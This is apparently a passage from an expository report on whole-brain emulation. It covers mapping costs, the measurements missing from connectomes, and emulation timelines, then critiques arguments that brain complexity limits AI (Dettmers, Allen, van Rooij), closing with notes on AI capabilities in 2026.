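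People therefore have to proofread the result. Correcting the nearby axon branches of one large mouse neuron takes about 40 hours. When a team released a map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex in 2024, software had found about 16,000 cells, and people had proofread 104 of them.

### What a wiring diagram costs

The first worm map cost about $5 million in today's money, or about $16,500 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent larval zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. The table shows what mapping a mouse or human brain would cost at several possible prices per neuron.

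| Price per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $0.01 | $700,000 | $860 million |

At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost more than a quarter of annual US GDP. The $100 figure is optimistic, because mammalian neurons are larger and more branched than those of a young fish. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. To map a whole brain for about $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to fall to around $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

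Mapping a mouse brain may be affordable. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading the map another $7 billion to $21 billion. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of proofread neurons to recognize realistic shapes. It rejects joins that would produce an implausible shape and makes proofreading about 84 times faster on high-quality images.

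At PATHFINDER's reported rate of 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. If proofreaders earned $10 an hour, that would cost $74 million. Proofreading a human brain at the same rate and wage would cost almost $180 billion, so mapping one would require another very large improvement.

Nobody has yet tested these methods on anything close to a whole mouse brain. The largest brain map to date is of the male fly's nervous system, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. A mouse brain has about 420 times as many neurons.

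### Adding the molecules

Electron microscopes reveal little about a cell's receptors, ion channels or neurotransmitters. Heavy metals stain membranes and proteins in general, so different receptors look much the same. Gap junctions are also hard to see because they are only about two nanometres wide.

In 2021 Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, examined them with an electron microscope, and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. A modeller could therefore estimate many connection strengths from images. Size is a much poorer guide to how a synapse will change with learning or how readily the receiving neuron fires.

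Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, can add some of the missing molecular information. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue evenly. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate points closer together than about 250 nanometres. If the tissue expands 16-fold in every direction, that limit corresponds to about 16 nanometres in the original brain. Researchers can also attach coloured labels to particular proteins, so the same images show both the wiring and some of the molecules.

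In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used a version of this method, called LICONN, to trace neurons in mouse brain tissue about as accurately as the best electron microscope methods. They also labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. Their microscope took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a mouse brain, compared with 80 for one of the fastest electron microscopes. But LICONN used a standard, relatively cheap microscope, and faster ones could probably produce the same images.

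The number of labels may be a harder limit. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers can distinguish about 20 proteins in expanded tissue, and scaling this up to a whole brain would require much faster staining. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels per neuron. Tavakoli's team trained a program to predict the locations of some proteins from the shape of the tissue alone. Such a program could reduce the number of labels needed, but only for molecules that leave a visible trace.

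Labels can also help with tracing. The research organisation E11 Bio uses viruses to deliver genes for marker proteins, so that each neuron makes its own random combination, or "barcode". If a slice is lost, researchers can use the barcodes to match the pieces of a neuron on either side. With 25 markers, each either present or absent, there are 2^25, or about 34 million, possible barcodes. Around 2,400 neurons in a human brain would share each one, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that only about 10 million neurons, or one in 8,000, would connect to a neuron with the same barcode. Many of those could be told apart by their location.

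However, only living neurons can make the marker proteins, and a recent virus that travels through the blood reaches just 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. Barcoding a particular person's brain would therefore require gene therapy before death, and much better gene therapy than anyone has now.

### Same wiring and activity, different circuits

Researchers could have a perfect wiring diagram and record every neuron, and still not know how a circuit works. Suppose neuron A connects to neurons B and C, and B also connects to C. B always fires at the same rate as A, and C's firing rate is a weighted sum of the other two:

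c = w₁a + w₂b

Suppose neuron C's firing rate is w₁ times A's rate plus w₂ times B's, and B normally fires at the same rate as A. In one circuit, w₁ is 0.9 and w₂ is 0.1. In another, the weights are swapped. When A fires 10 times a second, C does too in both circuits, and any two weights that add up to 1 would fit the recordings equally well. But if a researcher silences B, C slows to 9 spikes per second in the first circuit and 1 in the second. An emulation with the wrong weights would match the real circuit until something affected B without affecting A.

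Real neurons don't copy each other this exactly, so long recordings narrow down the possibilities, but they often still leave many. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 artificial networks on four tasks and found that networks could perform equally well while working very differently inside. Harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their connection strengths less alike. Demanding tests of behaviour may therefore not be enough to find the right connection strengths.

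A wiring diagram makes the problem much easier. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) used an artificial network, the teacher, to stand in for a brain. A second network, the student, had the teacher's exact wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest.

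The student network predicted the activity of unrecorded neurons well above chance when it had the wiring diagram, but failed without it. The number of neurons that had to be recorded depended on how many independent patterns made up the network's activity, not on the network's size. For example, if the activity of 10,000 neurons is always a mixture of three patterns, recording a handful may be enough. Two of the teacher networks used real fly wiring, one from a circuit that controls movement and the other from a circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing.

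This is encouraging for large brains, because it suggests that researchers may not have to record every neuron. But a circuit that tracks one direction has simple activity, and a whole human brain presumably has far more independent patterns of activity. The student's neurons also followed the same kind of equations as the teacher's, an advantage that no modeller of a real brain has.

A brain model with the right wiring but the wrong neuron properties can still give partly correct results. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen's team tested versions of their fly model with the full wiring but random values for the neurons and synapses. These versions correctly predicted whether cells preferred light or dark, but were poor at predicting their preferred direction of motion.

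The most direct way to find missing values is to interfere with the brain, for instance by using light to activate one neuron while recording others. In the example with A, B and C, silencing B once reveals more than years of observation. Biological knowledge also helps models predict the results of these experiments. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares networks that include biological constraints with standard ones, and the constrained networks perform better in conditions outside their training.

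These experiments are hard to scale up. Randi and colleagues activated one neuron every 30 seconds in their worm experiment. At that pace, activating every neuron in a mouse brain once would take 66 years, far longer than a mouse's lifespan of about two years. Researchers can activate many neurons together, but they cannot see most of the responses. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes reach only the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain, and the largest recordings cover about a million neurons.

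Recordings from people are far smaller. In one study of eight surgical patients, electrodes recorded 596 neurons in total, at most about 100 at a time, for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. They also cite a count of the single-neuron animal recordings in public archives, which totaled about 3.3 million neuron-hours. Recording a whole mouse brain for three minutes would produce more.

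They therefore want researchers to learn how structure relates to function in small animals, where they can measure both, and use that relationship to fill in the missing values for larger brains. Holler's result suggests this can work for synapse strength. But mammals have types of neuron that worms and flies lack, so researchers would also need many measurements from slices of mammalian brain.

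### What is lost when activity stops

Chemically fixing a brain stops its neurons from firing and lets the voltages across their membranes dissipate. A later scan therefore can't show what each neuron's voltage was, which spikes were traveling between neurons, or which synapses were temporarily low on neurotransmitter.

A modeller could replace some of this with typical values. Healthy neurons keep similar concentrations of sodium and potassium, so the emulation could start from those values, and its activity could then settle, much as a patient's brain restarts after deep cooling. Recent thoughts would be harder to recover. *Structural brain preservation* suggests that short-term memory depends on temporary states that current methods probably can't preserve. An emulated person might wake up with no memory of the last few minutes before preservation.

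Long-term memories have a better chance. The same paper cites research in which worms still showed signs of long-term memory after being frozen and thawed. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, co-written by one of the researchers behind that experiment, notes that nobody has independently replicated it.

Fixing a brain stops its activity, but it also prevents researchers from finding out how a neuron would have responded to an input, which may be the more serious loss. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists what else they might need to read a memory from a static map of a brain, 46.5 percent chose recordings of changing activity, while only 15.2 percent chose measurements of chemical and electrical gradients.

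To get both kinds of data from one animal, researchers must record its brain activity while it is alive, then fix, slice and scan its brain. The ZAPBench project has been trying to do this with a single young zebrafish since 2019. According to Schons, the work has taken hundreds of attempts and more than $10 million.

### Judging models by their measurements

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom concentrated on scanning and computing power. By 2025, computers were much faster, and Zanichelli and colleagues concluded that models "remain severely data-constrained". The two reports' concerns overlap, because a wiring diagram is also data, and nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at the necessary resolution. But the worm C. elegans has had a wiring diagram since 1986, and what is still missing is mainly data on its connection strengths, molecules and responses to interference. Neither a faster computer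 nor another electron microscope scan would supply those data.

A group led by Ruohan Zhang at the University of Warwick compares brain models by the measurements behind them. According to the university's *WMG academic leads review on digital twin brains* (2026), a model's accuracy on the group's "measurement-defined emulation scale" depends on how detailed and complete those measurements are and whether researchers can keep updating them, not simply on how many neurons the model has. The group is interested in digital twins, which are models of a particular living person's brain that change as the brain does.

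Lu's human model has more than 600,000 times as many neurons as Shiu's fly model, but its main structural data came from scans divided into cubes three millimetres wide, each containing about two million neurons on average. The fly model has measured wiring for nearly every neuron. However, the fly's brain no longer exists, whereas doctors can scan a living person again.

Zhang's group proposes combining electron microscope images of small regions, statistical maps of cell types, and MRI scans of the whole brain. This could be useful in medicine, for example to predict how a patient will respond to treatment. It is less promising for copying someone's memories. MRI can't show individual synapses, so the model would have to fill them in with averages. Updating the model matters less for an emulation than for a digital twin. An emulation only has to match the original brain at one moment, since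 the two would soon diverge anyway.

### When emulations might arrive

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years for around $100 million. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. These would be generic brains built from many individuals' data. He considers copying a particular person much more speculative.

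In his human budget, Schons assumes that prices will keep falling. Extrapolating from the mouse, he estimates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion, which is more than he expects the whole emulation to cost.

The neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues in 2024 were much less optimistic. Their median estimates were around 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for humans. They answered before PATHFINDER was released, so some of them may have been too pessimistic about mapping. But that wouldn't explain why they expected a worm emulation to take two decades, since the worm's wiring was already known. Schons has probably studied the practical steps more closely than most of them, though people who work on emulation may also be more inclined to believe in it.

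AI could bring these dates forward by tracing neurons, designing experiments and fitting models. Schons doubts it will speed up the whole process as much, because many steps involve handling tissue. Expanding and imaging a sample can take four or five days, and testing what a real mouse remembers after six months still requires a six-month wait.

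## Whether the cost of simulating a brain limits what software can do

Software might learn to do what people do even if nobody ever emulates a human brain. Some writers think the brain's complexity rules this out too, or at least puts it off for a very long time. They argue for this in different ways, but most assume that if the brain is hard to copy or understand, its abilities must be hard to match.

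### Dettmers's estimate

In 2015 the AI researcher Tim Dettmers argued that a technological singularity, in which AI overtakes people and transforms the world, was unlikely this century. He compared each neuron to a convolutional network, a kind of artificial neural network that passes small filters over its input, and estimated the computation in a whole brain:

8.6 × 10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 10^21 FLOP/s

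The first two numbers are the brain's 86 billion neurons and 200 updates per second. Each neuron has 10,000 synapses, and their inputs from the last five time steps still count. Each neuron also has 50 dendrites with five branches each, counted over five time steps as well.

Dettmers called the result a lower bound because it left out glia, gene regulation, most protein chemistry and the signals that travel back into the dendrites. The fastest supercomputer of the time, China's Tianhe-2, reached only 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s on a benchmark that involves moving a lot of data, as many practical programs do. Its speed would have to double 21 times to reach Dettmers's estimate. Computers would get there in 2053 if speed doubled every 1.8 years, or in 2078 if it doubled every three years. Because he considered the estimate too low, Dettmers thought that even a date after 2100 might be realistic.

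In 2021 Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, went through this calculation term by term. His main objection was to multiplying the number of synapses by the number of branches. This counts a separate operation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, although each synapse sits on only one branch. A program can instead calculate the effect of each synapse, total the effects on each branch, and then combine the branches. This takes about 10,000 + 250 operations rather than 10,000 × 250, or 244 times fewer. The difference is even greater for large cells such as Purkinje cells, which by Dettmers's figures have 100,000 synapses and roughly 10,000 branches. Dettmers's method needs a billion operations for each of these cells, compared with 110,000 for the alternative.

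Byrnes also objected to the two factors of five that represent time. They pair each of a synapse's last five time steps with each of a branch's last five, which multiplies the work by 25. A program can avoid nearly all of this extra work by storing the neuron's present state in a few variables and updating them, as the ELM neuron does. At any moment, most synapses have received no spike for hundreds of milliseconds, and skipping them reduces the work by roughly another factor of ten.

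Byrnes concluded that the total of 10^21 FLOP/s should be about 50,000 times lower. The result, 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, is within Carlsmith's range, but Byrnes asked readers not to treat it as his own estimate. He had shown that the argument for 10^21 fails, and he deferred to Carlsmith for an estimate.

Dettmers's figure omits some processes, but it still isn't a lower bound, because it overstates another part of the computation 50,000 times. The rough estimates given earlier for processes like the omitted ones total only 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

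### Doing the same job with less

Even a perfect estimate of the computation in a brain simulation would show only how much compute is sufficient to do what the brain does, while a limit on software depends on how much is necessary. Similarly, counting the bricks in the old bridge in Carlsmith's analogy shows how many are enough to build a bridge, but not the minimum needed.

Simulating a brain can take far more computation than the task the brain is doing. A person might need a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers on paper. Simulating that person's brain for a minute at 10^15 FLOP/s takes 6 × 10^16 operations, whereas a computer can multiply the numbers directly in one operation.

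People are unusually bad at arithmetic, so multiplication is an extreme case. The brain's methods may be much closer to the best possible for seeing, walking or judging someone's mood, which mattered more to our ancestors. But the amount of computing needed to simulate a brain doesn't show which tasks are like multiplication.

Software can also get exactly the same result with far fewer operations. Convolution, the central calculation in Dettmers's model, takes about n² multiplications if a program multiplies every number in one list of n numbers by every number in another. A method based on the fast Fourier transform takes a small multiple of n log₂ n. For a million numbers, that reduces a trillion multiplications to roughly a hundred million. The filters in Dettmers's neurons are too small to benefit much, but the example shows that the number of operations depends on the method. Similarly,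 two successive changes of method reduced the computation needed to model a single cortical neuron about a millionfold.

Dettmers anticipated this reply and called it arrogant, since nobody knows how the brain learns. He argued that neurons use so much energy that evolution must have optimised them heavily. It probably did, but to save energy in living cells, not to reduce the number of arithmetic operations on a chip. Evolution could also only modify brains that already existed.

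He made a better point when he complained that nobody could ever disprove the claim that a method needing less computation exists, because failing to find one doesn't show that there isn't one. But for the same reason, no amount of experience can establish his own conclusion that 10^21 FLOP/s is the minimum. Landgrebe and Smith's argument has the same gap, since they have to assume that a machine would need to model a brain to match human intelligence.

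The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared the problem to flight. The details of how a bird flies are extremely complicated, but an aeroplane needs little more than air flowing over a wing. Dettmers saw some truth in this and agreed that AI doesn't have to copy every detail of the brain. He thought the real question was which details it could leave out.

### Limits on hardware

In comments written by 2021, Dettmers went further and predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be physically impossible on classical (non-quantum) computers. By AGI he meant a system that responds like a competent person and makes no "silly" mistakes. He pointed out that structures cannot be smaller than atoms, that a chip can shed only so much heat per unit of area, and that signals cannot travel faster than light. Connecting more chips does not fully solve the problem, because the chips spend more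 of their time exchanging data. He thought another hundredfold improvement was realistic and anything more was wishful thinking. If quantum computers didn't overcome these limits by about 2037, he expected AGI would never arrive.

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Dettmers put more emphasis on memory. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but they do much less to make moving data to where a chip needs it more efficient. He argued that graphics chips' performance for their cost peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from changes that engineers can make only once, such as switching from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He predicted that scaling, the practice of improving AI by using more computing power, would keep working for one or two more years.

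The chips described earlier partly support his view. In 32-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra is only about four times as fast as the A100, which came out in 2020. Much of its headline speed comes from using fewer bits per number, and few bits are left to remove.

But these limits rule out human-level AI only if it needs more computing power than they allow. If 10^17 FLOP/s is enough, 20 Blackwell Ultras already do arithmetic fast enough. Even Dettmers's 10^21 would take about 215,000 of them at their peak 8-bit speed, and the largest data centres have more than that. Those data centres would still fall well short on the kind of benchmark he used in 2015, so he could fairly say that they haven't reached his target. The physical limits also restrict how good one chip can be, not its price or how many a company can buy.

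Dettmers also writes that Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two small Chinese companies, reached frontier performance without many resources. This weakens his case, because if better methods can replace computing power, software could keep improving after chips no longer do. He expects new methods to run into diminishing returns too, and his general rule is that linear progress needs exponential resources. If each equal step forward costs ten times as much as the last, a thousandfold increase in spending would buy only three more steps. That would slow AI down, but we still wouldn't know how many steps away human ability was.

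The writer Ramez Naam applied similar reasoning to AI that designs better AI. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

Naam assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. Nobody knows whether it does, but even on that assumption his calculation is wrong, because it leaves out what the team has already achieved. A team with an intelligence of 1 has built a mind with an intelligence of 2, which is a problem of difficulty 4. An AI with twice the team's ability should manage difficulty 8 in the same time, and so design a mind with an intelligence of √8, or about 2.8, which is 41 percent more than its own. The next two generations would reach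 3.4 and 3.7, and later ones would approach 4. Naam is therefore right that his assumption would prevent an explosion, but each generation would still be more intelligent than the one before.

### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted a singularity by 2045. They argued that faster computers are not much use without the right software, and that nobody could write that software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. In their view, as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more and more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake, and thought it would hold back AI as well.

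AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks Allen's argument into steps and lists three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. The argument works only if all three are out of reach.

Kurzweil's answer was that the brain's design can't be very complicated, because it has to fit in the genome. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) describes an earlier dispute with the biologist PZ Myers in which he used the same argument. The human genome has about 3.2 billion letters, or 800 million bytes at two bits per letter. Because the genome is so repetitive, Kurzweil thought lossless compression could reduce it to about 50 million bytes, which is smaller than many ordinary computer programs.

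Kurzweil and Myers agreed that nobody could reverse engineer the brain by reading its genome. DNA does nothing without a cell to express it, and a growing brain also depends on signals from the body and the outside world. A short description of a system can also be hard to find or take a lot of computation to run. The rules of chess fit on a page, but working out perfect play from them would take an infeasible amount of computation.

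The genome's size does suggest a narrower conclusion, that a fairly compact program might be able to learn most of what it needs to know. Fifty million bytes is 400 million bits, and an adult brain has perhaps 300 trillion synapses, so the genome has about one bit for every 750,000 synapses. That is too little to specify each connection, so the genome must encode general rules for growth and learning, and chance and experience determine the rest. This doesn't help with emulating a particular person, whose memories are not in the genome.

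AI developers have since had a lot of success with the third route. They write programs that adjust billions of numbers to fit a huge amount of data, and they still can't fully explain how the resulting systems work. A great deal of useful software didn't require a deep understanding of cognition. The complexity brake looks more plausible in neuroscience, where researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for 40 years and still can't simulate the worm properly. Allen and Greaves's argument is now a better reason to expect slow progress in emulation than in AI.

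### A proof about learning from behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more formal argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that cognition may be a form of computation, but say they have proved that creating human-like AI is intractable, meaning that the resources required become unmanageable as situations grow more complex.

They imagine an engineer who can collect perfect samples of human behaviour. Each sample pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to find a program, A, that is no longer than a set limit and does slightly better than chance:

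Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that are human-like in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time. The program has to beat guessing by a margin, ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The engineer also doesn't have to succeed every time.

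The proof relies on an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples that each pair a string of bits with a one-bit answer. The solver is also promised that either a short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed that deciding which is true is intractable.

Van Rooij and colleagues then suppose that the engineer has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. They feed it the samples from the puzzle and test the resulting program on new samples. If the program beats chance, there must be a program that predicts every answer. If it keeps failing, there almost certainly isn't one. The method would therefore solve an intractable puzzle quickly, which is a contradiction, so they conclude that no such method exists.

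They infer that today's AI systems are "decoys", which resemble people only until someone tests them carefully. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by van Rooij and Guest, predicts that the Sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof mistakenly switches from one kind of sample to another. The engineer's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to the puzzle, whose samples can follow any pattern that a fast program could generate. A method might do well on human behaviour and fail on the puzzle. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern the puzzle allows, which computer scientists have known in roughly this form since the 1980s.

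Guerzhoy points out that replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" would leave the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then show that no program could learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, but a neural network learned to do this in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues limit the patterns to those a fast process could generate, but Guerzhoy thinks this excludes too little. It still allows the output of cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can learn to predict the result. Nobody has shown that everyday human behaviour contains anything like that. Human behaviour is highly structured, and a method with suitable built-in assumptions can use that structure. Children learn human behaviour, so at least one suitable set of assumptions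 exists, although evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it.

Van Rooij and colleagues also say their result is a reliable lower bound, because they gave the engineer better data than any real engineer has. Guerzhoy replies that they made the task harder in another way, by requiring success on arbitrary patterns. He claims only that their proof doesn't rule out human-like AI, not that he has proved it possible.

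Even a sound version of the proof would not apply to emulation, because its imaginary engineer sees only people's behavior, whereas someone building an emulation would also have a scan of the brain that produces it.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluation organisation METR reported the length of task that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and the length is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

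AI has also produced new mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns rules that turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. It says that if such a rule stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another rule of the same kind can undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. A search can therefore succeed in a particular case even when searches of that kind are hopeless in general.

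These systems almost certainly use much less computation than Dettmers's lower bound of 10^21 FLOP/s. A language model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but a generous guess is ten trillion active parameters. A model that size producing a thousand tokens a second would need 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 50,000 times less than Dettmers's bound.

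Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a fairer comparison might include the years a person spends learning. At Dettmers's rate, a brain would perform about 7 × 10^29 operations in its first 20 years. A data centre with 400,000 Blackwell Ultras running at peak 8-bit speed for six months could perform about 3 × 10^28. The minimum computation needed for the tasks that AI can already do is lower than the estimate of 10^21 operations per second implies.

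These successes don't strictly contradict van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem is about what happens as situations become more and more complex, and no finite list of successes could refute it. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't show that AI will fail at any particular level of complexity or within the next few decades. METR also measures whether a model completes a task, not whether it works as a person would, and a model could imitate a human programmer poorly and still write better programs.

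Dettmers wrote in January 2026 that AI agents should produce more than 90 percent of code and text. This is consistent with his other views, because his definition of AGI includes physical work, and he thinks training data for robots is too expensive to collect. METR's tasks are mostly software, so its results provide little evidence about whether an AI could cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, look after a toddler, or get steadily better at a job over several years.

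Reliability is another open question. A model with an even chance of completing each task in a project of ten consecutive tasks will finish the project about 0.1 percent of the time, unless it can detect and correct its failures. Dettmers's complaint about silly mistakes may therefore still be valid. Success at programming and mathematics gives us no reason to think that software can reproduce a particular person's memories, or that it has any experiences.

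### What a valid lower bound would have to prove

Computer scientists can sometimes prove that a task needs a minimum amount of work. Suppose a program sorts ten numbered cards by comparing two at a time. The cards can start in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. Since 2^21 is about 2.1 million and 2^22 is about 4.2 million, any such program needs at least 22 comparisons for some starting orders.

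Unlike any estimate based on neurons, this proof covers programs that nobody has thought of yet. But the bound applies only to programs that work by comparing cards, so it doesn't cover a program that puts each card straight into a numbered slot.

To prove something similar about human abilities, researchers would first have to define the task exactly, including how many mistakes are acceptable. Nobody has done this for "behaving like a person". They would then have to show that every possible program needs more than a certain amount of computation in the situations people actually face, not just in the worst possible ones. They would also have to calculate that amount for situations of realistic size, because a proof that the computation eventually grows very fast doesn't establish how much is needed at those sizes.

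Minimum computing requirements are easier to prove for emulation, because the task specifies a level of detail. If an emulation has to record the independent states of 10^25 molecules, it needs at least 10^25 bits of memory. But this minimum applies only to emulations at that level of detail, not to other software with the same abilities.

Memory also sets a modest lower bound on the storage software needs to reproduce human behaviour. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that a person retains about a billion bits of information over a lifetime. If that is right, no program could reproduce any given person's memories in full without storing about a billion bits, because with fewer it couldn't have a different state for each possible set of memories. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, about a thousandth of the storage in an ordinary phone, so this requirement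 doesn't limit software in practice.
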